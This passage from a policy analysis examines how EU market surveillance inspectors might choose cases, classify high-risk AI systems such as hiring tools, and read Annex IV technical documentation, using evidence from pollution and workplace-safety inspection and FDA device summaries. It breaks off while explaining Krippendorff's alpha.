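| Rigid rule following | Pursue a missing declaration and leave the disputed bias test alone | Formal faults form a larger share of findings in offices with fewer technical staff |
| Rule bending | Put off a formal finding so that a helpful company has more than 15 working days to fix a fault | Longer informal phases for cooperative companies, at similar levels of risk |
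| Using personal resources | Learn to test models in the evenings | Testing stops when one particular inspector leaves |
| Seeking help from the company | Ask the provider's engineers whether their own test is adequate | Decisions repeat the provider's explanation, and independent testers often disagree with it |
| Moving with the company | Design a new test together with the provider | Joint tests find faults that the provider's own test missed |

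Each of these practices can have an innocent explanation. Slow answers may mean that an inspector is being careful. To check, researchers could follow one office through a sudden rise in complaints, for example after a newspaper story about a hiring tool, and see whether inspectors spend less time on each case as well as taking longer to reply. Standard questionnaires help inspectors treat companies equally and help new inspectors remember what to ask. They do harm when they leave out the subject of the problem, such as employment gaps, and nobody adds a question about it.

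Deference to a provider's engineers is harder to detect because the engineers will often be right. Comparing an inspector's decisions with the company's explanations would show only that the two agree. A researcher would need to have an independent tester check a sample of the inspector's files, then count how often the inspector had accepted a claim that does not hold up. Even that comparison would be distorted if inspectors selected easy cases, since they might never examine the most doubtful systems.

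The predictions also depend on whether inspectors lack time or knowledge. Inspectors short of time will ration it and follow routines, while those who lack knowledge will rely on the company's engineers or limit themselves to formal faults, on which the engineers cannot out-argue them. Suppose an authority doubles its staff by hiring generalists. If this reasoning is right, complainants will get faster answers, but inspectors will defer to providers about as much as before. If deference also falls, then time was the real constraint, and many of the worries about technical skill would be exaggerated.

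### Inspection without an encounter

This analysis assumes that theories about teachers and police officers also apply to inspectors who read files, but many of the pressures Lipsky described come from constant contact with citizens. Officials decide quickly partly because the client in front of them will take hesitation for incompetence. Police officers and teachers may also face violence. An AI inspector can put the file down, look up a term and return to it later. Lipsky contrasted street-level work with that of other bureaucrats, who can at least sometimes work out whether getting more information is worth the effort.

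Tummers and his co-authors deliberately counted only what officials do while dealing with clients, and left out support from colleagues. A desk inspector stuck on a statistical question will probably turn to a colleague first. The percentages for teachers and police officers exclude such help, so they cannot be used to predict how often AI inspectors will cope in each way.

Still, there is evidence that officials also use coping strategies when they deal with clients remotely. *Navigating Hybrid Social Work Post-COVID* (2026) draws on interviews with 26 Swedish social workers who dealt with clients partly online after the pandemic. Some of their strategies were meant to make the work faster and more efficient. They also practised digital rationing, changing how they set up their digital tools so that clients could reach them less easily. An AI authority could similarly limit complaints by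 using a form that accepts only certain categories.

One of the Dutch physicians told Tummers that managers sometimes pressed for a quick reassessment by telephone and paperwork, without seeing the client. The equivalent for an AI inspector is to assess a system from its documents without running it. Because this may be the normal procedure for inspectors rather than a shortcut, an authority could skip running the system in every case without anyone feeling that they had left out a step.

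Officials were also deciding cases from documents long before AI. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, recounts how a welfare applicant who could not find her citizenship papers offered the caseworker a slip on which she had once copied her date of birth. When the caseworker told the story, the others laughed. They shared a firm sense of which papers counted as proof, and a note in the applicant's own handwriting did not count. A provider's bias test is also written by the interested party, although it follows a method and the inspector can demand the data behind it. But AI inspectors do not yet share a sense of what is good enough, and until they do, each will have to judge the evidence alone.

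Distance also weakens the motive that led so many teachers and health workers to help. They could see the person who needed them. An inspector may see the applicants a hiring tool rejects only as rows in a dataset, and may close the case without speaking to any of them. Requiring inspectors to interview a few affected people before closing a complaint would restore some of that contact with little extra work, though whether it would change decisions is unknown.

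Workload is the remaining uncertainty. Lipsky wrote that his analysis depends on the working conditions he listed. He added that lawyers in a legal aid office that took only four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Some AI authorities may have similarly light caseloads in 2028, because the exemption for older systems will keep many files out of reach and few people will know they can complain. Their inspectors would have little reason to ration their time. They might still defer to the provider's engineers, because having time to read a bias test does not give an inspector the statistical knowledge to judge it.

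## Choosing cases and deciding whether the rules apply

Inspectors have to choose which systems to examine, and the law leaves most of that choice to the authority. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on product inspection calls for a risk-based approach. Under Article 11, authorities consider the possible hazard, the company's record, complaints and media reports, among other things. The article does not rank these factors, so an office could comply whether it put complaints or hazards first.

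Because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, the best evidence on how to choose comes from pollution control and workplace safety.

### How a case reaches an inspector

| Route | How it works | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement writes to the authority | Harm that people cannot see or cannot trace to software |
| Incident report | The provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it | Small harms spread over many people |
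| Public register | An inspector searches the EU database of high-risk systems | Systems whose providers wrongly consider them low-risk |
| Press story | A journalist or researcher makes a fault public | Obscure products, and systems that outsiders cannot test |
| Referral | Another authority passes on what it has found | Problems outside every other authority's field |
| Planned campaign | The authority checks many products of one kind | Faults in every other kind of product |
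| Random draw | The authority picks systems from a list by lot | Rare faults, and systems missing from the list |

People can complain only if they know that software took part in the decision and suspect that it went wrong. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 10,000 people. If one in five knows that software ranked them, one in 50 of those suspects unfairness, and one in ten of those writes to the authority, the authority gets four letters. New York City's hiring-tool law relied on complaints and drew very few. A complaint also does not guarantee an investigation, because Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority to take it into account.

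Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident. A gas explosion is obvious, but a hiring tool that takes six points off some applicants' scores produces no single event to report. A breach of fundamental rights law can count as a serious incident, but the provider would have to conclude that its own product discriminates before reporting one.

Press coverage helps inspectors choose cases most when the product is already famous. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Journalists are unlikely to take as much interest in a company that sells a CV ranker to 300 mid-sized employers.

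The European Commission explains that authorities must share the results of their risk evaluations with each other, so a finding in one country can also start a case in another.

Planned campaigns suit faults that an inspector can find without special skills. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026, and companies that ignore the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Checking customer-service chatbots would be a good first campaign for an office without data scientists, because an inspector could open 100 of them in a week and note which ones pass themselves off as human.

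How an authority chooses cases also affects the companies it doesn't inspect. *Street-level bureaucrats and regulatory deterrence* (2022) lists fear of detection as one reason firms comply, alongside civic duty and social pressure. If an authority acts only on complaints, a company has little to fear as long as the people it harms don't notice. Random selection gives every company on the list some chance of being inspected.

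### Evidence from Gujarat and the United States

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested how well inspectors choose which plants to inspect, using an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that the regulator had to assign extra inspections at random to half of 960 plants, starting in August 2009. This doubled the inspection rate in that half. The officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know which group it was in.

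Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator picks its targets. They found that half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

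The factor of three depends on the model, so it is less certain than the experimental finding that random inspections caught fewer of the worst polluters. The regulator's choices could also have been better, because its information about pollution was poor.

Even after choosing the right plant, the regulator often took no action. Duflo and colleagues divided each case into rounds in which the regulator and the plant took turns to act. In the group without extra inspections, the regulator left the plant alone in about 83% of its turns. When a pollution reading was more than five times the limit, the regulator was only 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to leave the plant alone, depending on the calculation.

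In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a fixed rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety agency, used to choose workplaces for inspection. OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, often two to four times the national average, and randomly chose which of them to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, reports that the sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and that an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

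Johnson and colleagues estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The analysis they had specified in advance gave a weaker result, a 4% fall over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures considers this estimate conservative because over the following three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery.

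The larger gain would have come from inspecting different workplaces. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well, and it is simpler because it requires predicting injuries but not how each employer would respond.

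In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers explain why past injury records are a weak guide to where inspectors should go. A workplace that was dangerous last year may be safe now, and the most dangerous employer may not be the one that improves after an inspection. Employers also supply the records, and The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that relying on them sends inspectors to firms that fully comply while grave dangers elsewhere go unnoticed. AI incident reports could have the same defect, because a provider that looks hard for faults will have more to report than one that never looks.

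The two studies are compatible because neither compared inspectors with a forecast. In Gujarat, local judgement beat a lottery, and in the United States, a statistical forecast beat a simple rule. Inspectors probably choose well when they know the sites and find out whether their suspicions were right. A forecast has the advantage when an authority has recorded the harm in thousands of past cases, far more than any inspector could remember.

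A new AI authority's inspectors will not have watched AI companies for years, and nobody counts unfair rejections the way OSHA counts injuries. If the authority trained a model on its own early cases, the model might mainly predict which products attract complaints. Medical device inspectors are an exception, and their judgement deserves more weight.

Choosing some inspections at random would help an authority find out what it is missing. Suppose an office can examine 140 systems a year and picks 14 of them at random. If one system in five had a serious fault, the chance of finding none among the 14 would be about 4%, so finding none would suggest that serious faults were less common than that. If only one in 20 had such a fault, the chance of finding none would be nearly 50%. A small random sample can therefore reveal common faults but not rule out rare ones.

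### Three systems in three different orders

Poland's planned AI commission would have to choose between very different products. Suppose three are waiting: an exam-proctoring tool that watches students through their webcams and flags suspected cheating, a bank's credit-scoring model, and software that controls the pressure in a regional gas network. All three uses can fall under Annex III, provided the gas software is a safety component. The rankings below are rough judgements.

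| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely complaints | Exam proctoring | Credit scoring | Gas controller |
| Ease of proof | Credit scoring | Exam proctoring | Gas controller |
| Worst possible harm | Gas controller | Credit scoring | Exam proctoring |

Students accused of cheating soon learn of the accusation and can compare experiences with classmates. Borrowers know that the bank refused them but may know little about the score. Hardly anyone outside the gas company knows that the controller exists.

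The credit model is probably the easiest to check because the bank has scores and repayment records for thousands of customers. An inspector can check whether people with the same score repay equally often, whatever their sex or age, but the records cannot show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. To check the proctoring tool, someone has to recruit volunteers to sit a mock exam without cheating, then count the false alarms. An office with its own test laboratory might find this easier than analysing the bank's data. The gas controller is the hardest to check because nobody can safely provoke a dangerous fault on a live network, and any simulation would probably come from the operator.

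The worst outcomes differ much more. A faulty gas controller could kill people or leave a city without heating in winter. A biased credit model could deny loans to thousands of people, and a false accusation of cheating could set a student back a year.

Adding up the ranks as a compromise puts the gas controller last, with seven points to the proctoring tool's six and the credit model's five, even though the controller could do the worst damage. A busy office could easily reach the same result without a formula, because complaints arrive without the office looking for them and easy cases close quickly.

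The American study suggests also asking how much harm an inspection would prevent. If the gas operator already answers to a safety regulator with its own engineers, an AI inspector might add little. But if that regulator has never examined the software, an AI inspector might be the first to find a serious fault. An authority could reserve perhaps a fifth of its inspection time for the most hazardous systems, whether or not anyone has complained about them, so that the gas controller would eventually be inspected.

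### The AI Board has published no common priorities

The AI Board, where EU governments coordinate their work on the Act, could agree on which systems to inspect first. The European Commission's page on the Board lists ten meetings up to November 2026 and six endorsed documents. Three of the documents concern technical standards, two voluntary codes of practice, and one medical devices. None sets enforcement priorities.

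The AI Board has at least discussed enforcement priorities. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, lists them among the topics of its meeting on 17 September but does not say what they were. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) mentions only the Commission's enforcement activities and the next steps in applying the Act. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that in November governments described their experience with appointing market surveillance authorities and dealing with prohibited practices.

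Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission's priorities for 2026 were procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes and the AI Office's market surveillance role. These priorities do not help a national inspector choose between a proctoring tool and a credit model. Until the Board agrees on more specific priorities, a company could face a campaign in one country and no attention in the next.

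### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

In every case, the inspector has to establish that the high-risk duties apply. The provider classifies the system, and the market surveillance authority supervises that decision. To help both, the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The consultation was extended and closed on 23 July, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

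The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them. Inexperienced inspectors have good reason to do so, because the guidelines give examples, and a decision that matches an example is easier to defend.

Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation. Suppose a company's terms of service forbid using its general office assistant in recruitment, but its website shows a manager asking the assistant to rank five applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the ban would not keep the product out of the high-risk class, because the company promotes the forbidden use. If the company instead advertised the assistant for every kind of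 office work and excluded nothing, the intended purpose would also include high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones.

An inspector can often settle such a case by comparing the contract with the brochure. The comparison requires careful reading but little knowledge of machine learning, so a consumer lawyer might do it better than a data scientist.

The customer can also change the classification. If an employer starts ranking applicants with a product that was not high-risk, the employer may take on the provider's duties. An inspector therefore has to ask how the employer uses the tool as well as how the company sells it.

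### When the provider exempts its own system

Even a system with a use listed in Annex III can escape the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), as legislators adopted it in 2024, a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, systems like these might qualify:

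- A tool that converts CVs into one file format performs a narrow procedural task.
- A tool that tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished report improves the result of completed human work.
- A tool that checks whether a recruiter's past scores departed from the usual pattern detects such deviations without replacing the recruiter's assessment.
- A tool that translates application letters before a recruiter reads them performs a preparatory task.

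A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work. A tool that scores applicants on their CVs almost certainly does this, so its provider should not be able to claim the exemption.

Other hiring tools are harder to classify. A tool that only copies dates from CVs into a spreadsheet seems to perform a narrow procedural task. But if it also calculates the months between jobs and highlights long gaps in red, recruiters may start rejecting applicants with those gaps. The provider can say that the software made no decision, and the inspector then has to find out how much it influenced the recruiters.

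A provider may also argue that a human makes the final choice. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), this argument fails under the Commission's draft guidelines if the person cannot in fact overturn the system's output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that regulators can see whether a company has assigned and trained someone to supervise the system, but that this is weak evidence that the person can overrule it. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and 45.5% of their errors with AI assistance were due to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

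An inspector could ask the employer how often recruiters interviewed someone whom the tool had ranked low. If they did so in only three cases out of 1,000, their review might be a formality. But the tool might instead have ranked the applicants well, so the inspector would need to look at some of the rejected CVs before deciding.

Inspectors may often find it unclear whether a system is high-risk. In 2023, the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found 18% high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear. The sample was not random and the Act was still a draft, so these shares could be quite different today. If they held in a market of 500 systems, inspectors would face 90 clearly high-risk systems and 200 unclear ones.

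The Commission's examples should settle some of these, but others will change with the law. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year, and it can add uses or change the conditions for exemption.

### Challenging the exemption

The 2024 text requires a provider that claims the exemption to write down its reasons before selling the system and to show them to the authority on request. It also requires the provider to register the exempt system in the EU database, a requirement the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish. Inspectors and providers should check the consolidated text to see how the 2026 amendments treat these duties. Without registration, an authority would have no ready-made list of exempt systems and might not learn of a system until someone complained.

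Under Article 80 of the 2024 text, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempt system is really high-risk must evaluate the provider's classification using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the system is high-risk, the authority must require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, as does one that misclassified the system on purpose to avoid the rules.

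That purpose will be hard to prove, because a provider can make an honest mistake in a doubtful case. A provider that is unsure therefore has some incentive to claim the exemption. If nobody challenges the claim, the provider avoids the cost of the high-risk duties, and if an inspector does, the provider may only have to do the work later.

Once the duties apply, an authority could reduce that incentive by asking every provider of an exempt hiring tool it knows of for its written reasons and comparing the answers. If eight companies treat gap detection as high-risk and a ninth calls it a preparatory task, the inspector has a good reason to start with the ninth.

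## Reading the technical documentation

Once an inspector has established that the hiring tool is high-risk, they next read the provider's 200 pages of technical documentation. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to keep this documentation up to date and to give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". An inspector who cannot follow the file so has legal grounds to ask for a clearer one, although the article does not specify how much technical knowledge the reader should have.

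### What must be in the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation in nine points. An inspector can check each point at three depths. A presence check shows whether the file contains a required item, with a date and signature where the law demands them. A consistency check compares parts of the file with each other and with outside material, such as the company's advertising. A technical check shows whether the evidence supports the provider's conclusions. The table puts presence and consistency checks in the middle column because both take patience but little technical training.

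| Part of the file | What a non-specialist can check | What needs technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| General description (point 1) | The provider's name and the version are there, and the stated purpose matches the sales material | Whether other software connected to the system changes its results |
| Design choices (point 2) | The provider explains what the system optimises for and which trade-offs it made | Whether another design would have avoided a known weakness |
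| Data (point 2) | The provider states where the data came from and whom they cover | Whether the data resemble the people the system will assess |
| Testing (points 2 to 4) | Test reports have dates and signatures, concern the version on sale, and add up | Whether the metric suits the task and the test data are representative |
| Human oversight (points 2 and 3) | The instructions explain how a person can overrule the system | Whether that person sees enough to notice a mistake |
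| Risk management (point 5) | Every listed risk has a countermeasure | Whether the failure cases are realistic |
| Changes (points 2 and 6) | Dates and version numbers match | Whether a change made the system worse for anyone |
| Standards and declaration (points 7 and 8) | The standards exist in the cited version, and the declaration names this system | Whether the provider's own solutions work where it applied no standard |
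| Monitoring plan (point 9) | The provider names the data it will collect after sale | Whether those data would reveal a slow decline |

In practice the columns overlap. Annex IV requires the provider to explain what the system is "designed to optimise for", and the provider may answer in plain words. If it writes that the tool learned to predict which applicants recruiters had invited in the past, a consumer lawyer can see that the tool may also have learned the recruiters' dislike of employment gaps.

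An inspector can also compare dates. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign every report. If a report is dated three weeks after the declaration of conformity, the provider may have declared the system compliant before finishing the tests. The inspector can ask the person who signed the report what happened.

Omissions are harder to judge because providers have to include the items only "as applicable". A company that sells only software can leave out photographs of a product's markings. It might also claim that the section on planned changes does not apply, and to check that claim, the inspector would need to know whether the company retrains its model.

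The 2026 amendments allow small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger companies, to provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission has to draw up. A fixed form would make presence checks quicker and let an inspector compare companies box by box. It would probably also contain fewer details to compare with each other, so consistency checks would find less. Company size is a poor guide to risk here, since a company with 12 employees can sell software that ranks a million applicants.

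### What an accuracy of 92% can hide

Suppose the provider tested its tool on 10,000 past applicants. It counted a result as correct if the tool and a panel of experienced recruiters agreed on whether to interview the person. They agreed in 9,200 cases, so the provider reports an accuracy of 92%. The file does not break the result down as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Applicants | Number tested | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
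|---|---|---|---|---|
| No employment gap over a year | 9,500 | 8,850 | 650 | 93.2% |
| Employment gap over a year | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 800 | 92.0% |

The tool is wrong about people with a long gap more than four times as often as about other people. People with a long gap make up only a twentieth of the test, so they hardly affect the average.

A presence check would probably miss this, because the documentation includes the accuracy figure and the signed report. Annex IV also requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, and the provider has included a table for men and women, so the inspector ticks that box as well. Suppose the test covered 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and 350 of the 500 people with long gaps were women. If the tool treats the sexes alike apart from that, it would be about 92.5% accurate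 for men and 91.5% for women, which most readers would call nearly equal.

A consistency check might provide a clue. The provider may say in its description of the test data that 5% of the applicants had a gap of more than a year, although none of the results tables has a row for them. Or the instructions may advise employers to review "unusual careers" by hand. An attentive reader would then know that something was missing, but not how serious the problem was. If the provider never mentioned gaps, the reader would have nothing to compare.

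A data scientist with access to the test data could calculate the 70% directly and then check whether it might be due to chance. With 500 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the difference. If the test had included only 20 people with gaps and the tool had been right about 14, the result would also be 70%, but the margin would be about 20 points and the inspector could conclude very little. The data scientist would have to be careful when comparing hundreds of small groups, because some will have done badly by luck.

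The accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between marking down a good applicant and marking up a weak one, and only the good applicant has grounds to complain. The recruiters on the panel may have been biased against applicants with gaps, in which case a tool with the same bias would score well. The test group may also differ from real applicants. If one in five applicants at a particular employer has a long gap, the tool's overall accuracy there would be about 88.5%.

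An inspector who cannot write code can still expose the gap in accuracy by asking the provider, "For which group of applicants is the tool least accurate, how many of them did you test, and how many results were correct?" Dividing the number of correct results by the number tested gives the accuracy for that group. The inspector should also ask for the same figures for the group the complaint concerns, because the provider might choose groups that make the tool look good. If the provider never recorded employment gaps, it can work them out from the dates on the CVs.

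The question is worth asking about any system. A tool that is 92% accurate on 10,000 people makes 800 mistakes, so it could be wrong about every member of a group of 800 and still be 92% accurate overall.

This method works only if someone thinks of the right group, which here came from the job applicant's complaint. The inspector also has to trust the provider's count or find someone who can repeat it.

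### What a harmonised standard does for the reader

A harmonised standard can spare a non-specialist from deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means. If a future standard required providers to report accuracy separately for every group that made up at least 2% of the test, an inspector could find the missing row for people with gaps through a presence check. Experts would make the difficult judgements once, when they wrote the standard, and inspectors could apply them in every case.

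According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has confirmed that it accurately reflects the Act and then had its reference published in the Official Journal. An inspector can still overturn that presumption with evidence, such as a test in which the system fails. The list of standards in the file is only the provider's claim to have followed them, and the provider may have applied a standard only in part.

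The only AI standard that has reached this stage is EN 18286, on quality management. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its publication in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard changes little for the inspector with the hiring tool, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, includes the sentence "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a company organises its work, including its procedures for controlling development and keeping documents, so a company could follow every clause and still sell a tool that is 70% accurate for people with employment gaps.

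Standards on the systems themselves are still being developed. The standards bodies sent out the draft *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) for comment in May. They sent out the cybersecurity draft the same month, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists a framework for trustworthy AI and a checklist for managing AI risks as under development. The checklist might be the most useful of these to an office without data scientists.

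EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to reach the Official Journal. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January and takes as long, providers could rely on it from about April 2027, well before the rules for hiring tools begin to apply in December. A standard adopted in autumn 2027 might not reach the Journal by then.

To publish standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC will skip the usual final vote on a draft if its consultation goes well, and deal with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first editions may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, and inspectors will have to check which edition a provider used. Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards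 for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to make the process more open.

Until more standards exist, a non-specialist inspector can use point 7 of Annex IV to check a file. It requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standard to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The inspector can list the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and look for a description of how the provider met each one. A file that lists only EN 18286 is incomplete. Cybersecurity can be an exception, because the 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union accept some products that already meet the EU's separate cybersecurity law.

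### When the system changes and the file does not

The file describes the version the provider tested, but the employer may be using a later one. An update requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

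*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how difficult this can be with the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients than the developers expected. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Overall accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is now a different system and needs a full reassessment.

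Stable accuracy is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. In the hiring example, retraining could cut accuracy for people with long gaps from 80% to 70%. That would add 50 mistakes in 10,000 cases but lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Providers can also plan changes in advance. If a provider describes monthly retraining in the original file and assesses its effects, the retraining does not count as a substantial modification. The plan should set a limit, such as cancelling any update that lowers accuracy for a listed group by more than two points, because otherwise the provider could present almost any result of retraining as planned. An inspector can check whether the plan has a limit, but whether two points is the right one is a technical question.

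An inspector doesn't need technical expertise to check version numbers. The inspector can ask the employer which version is running and compare it with the version in the latest test report. If the employer is running version 4.7 and the provider last tested version 4.2, the inspector should ask what changed in between and who checked the changes.

Different customers may also have different versions at the same time. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for deciding when two copies of a stand-alone system count as the same. This matters when an inspector finds a fault at one employer and the provider replies that its other 300 customers use another configuration. Ferrario proposes treating two systems as identical if they have the same function, the same commitments on, for example, accuracy and fairness, and the same measured performance against those commitments. The proposal would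 at least require the provider to produce comparable figures for both copies. Applied strictly, though, it could class two copies as different systems because of a trivial difference in performance, so an authority would still have to decide how much variation to tolerate.

A start-up that rents its language model from another company has to document a system it only partly built. Annex IV requires it to explain how it used or modified pre-trained systems from others, but it may know almost nothing about their training data. The supplier might also update the model, which would change the start-up's system even if its own software stayed the same.

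The amended Act addresses part of this through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change.

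An inspector can ask to see the agreement, check that the file names the exact model version, and find out whether the supplier has to announce updates. The start-up may have little bargaining power with the supplier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored large AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The index measures only public disclosure, so paying customers may learn more.

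The monitoring plan is supposed to catch problems that arise after sale. Legislators wanted a compulsory template for it but dropped the idea in 2026 to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. Inspectors may therefore receive plans in many formats, which would make it harder to notice what a company has left out.

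### How complete and accurate real documentation is

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly any technical documentation written for the AI Act is public. The closest evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for many of the medical devices it authorises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, and rates the agency's accountability as strong, partly because of these summaries.

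The summaries often leave out basic information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 of them on whether they included 17 kinds of information about how companies had developed and tested the device. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, which an inspector could have caught just by checking whether one was there. The average rose by less than one point after the FDA issued new principles in 2021.

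Information about demographic groups is particularly scarce. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and about 82% did not give their ages. Without these details, a reader cannot look for a result like the 70% in the hiring example.

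These studies cover only public documents. The FDA's reviewers see much longer files, as AI Act inspectors will, so the gaps do not prove that manufacturers failed to do the work. But the gaps suggest that companies rarely volunteer results for separate groups, so Annex IV's requirement to include them is valuable.

Developers who document their models voluntarily show a similar pattern. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that developers post alongside models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often and frequently left out limitations and evaluation results. An inspector short of time might therefore check a file's limitations and evaluation results first.

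The accuracy of documentation is harder to study than its completeness, because someone has to test the system again. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) retested a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic, which makes the tool, had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers measured 0.63, and the tool missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The case is older and covers a single hospital, but even a careful reading of the documentation would not have revealed the difference.

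An inspector also cannot take fluent, detailed prose as a sign that anyone ran the tests it describes. Marino and colleagues could not get real files, so they had a small language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Legal experts rated the plausibility of each excerpt from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 4. However, the experts knew they were judging excerpts for a research project, and an excerpt is easier to invent than 200 consistent pages.

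Annex IV requires the test logs as well as the reports, so an inspector can check whether the tool still produces the logged scores. The inspector could pick ten applicants from the log, ask the provider to run the same ten CVs through the tool on a shared screen, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the provider may have updated the model since the test, or the log may be wrong, and the provider has to explain which.

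## How far the verdict depends on the inspector

Two inspectors can read the same technical documentation and disagree about whether the system meets the requirements. Marino and colleagues came closest to testing this by having several people score each of their 120 fictional excerpts.

### One excerpt, three readers

Each excerpt described how a provider had dealt with one article of the Act, such as the one on risk management or the one on data. Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student read the excerpts. The researchers gave them a training session, asked them to study the Act for an hour, and told them to allow about 20 minutes per excerpt. Three of the six scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

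To measure agreement, Marino and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much the readers disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled all the scores and dealt them out at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

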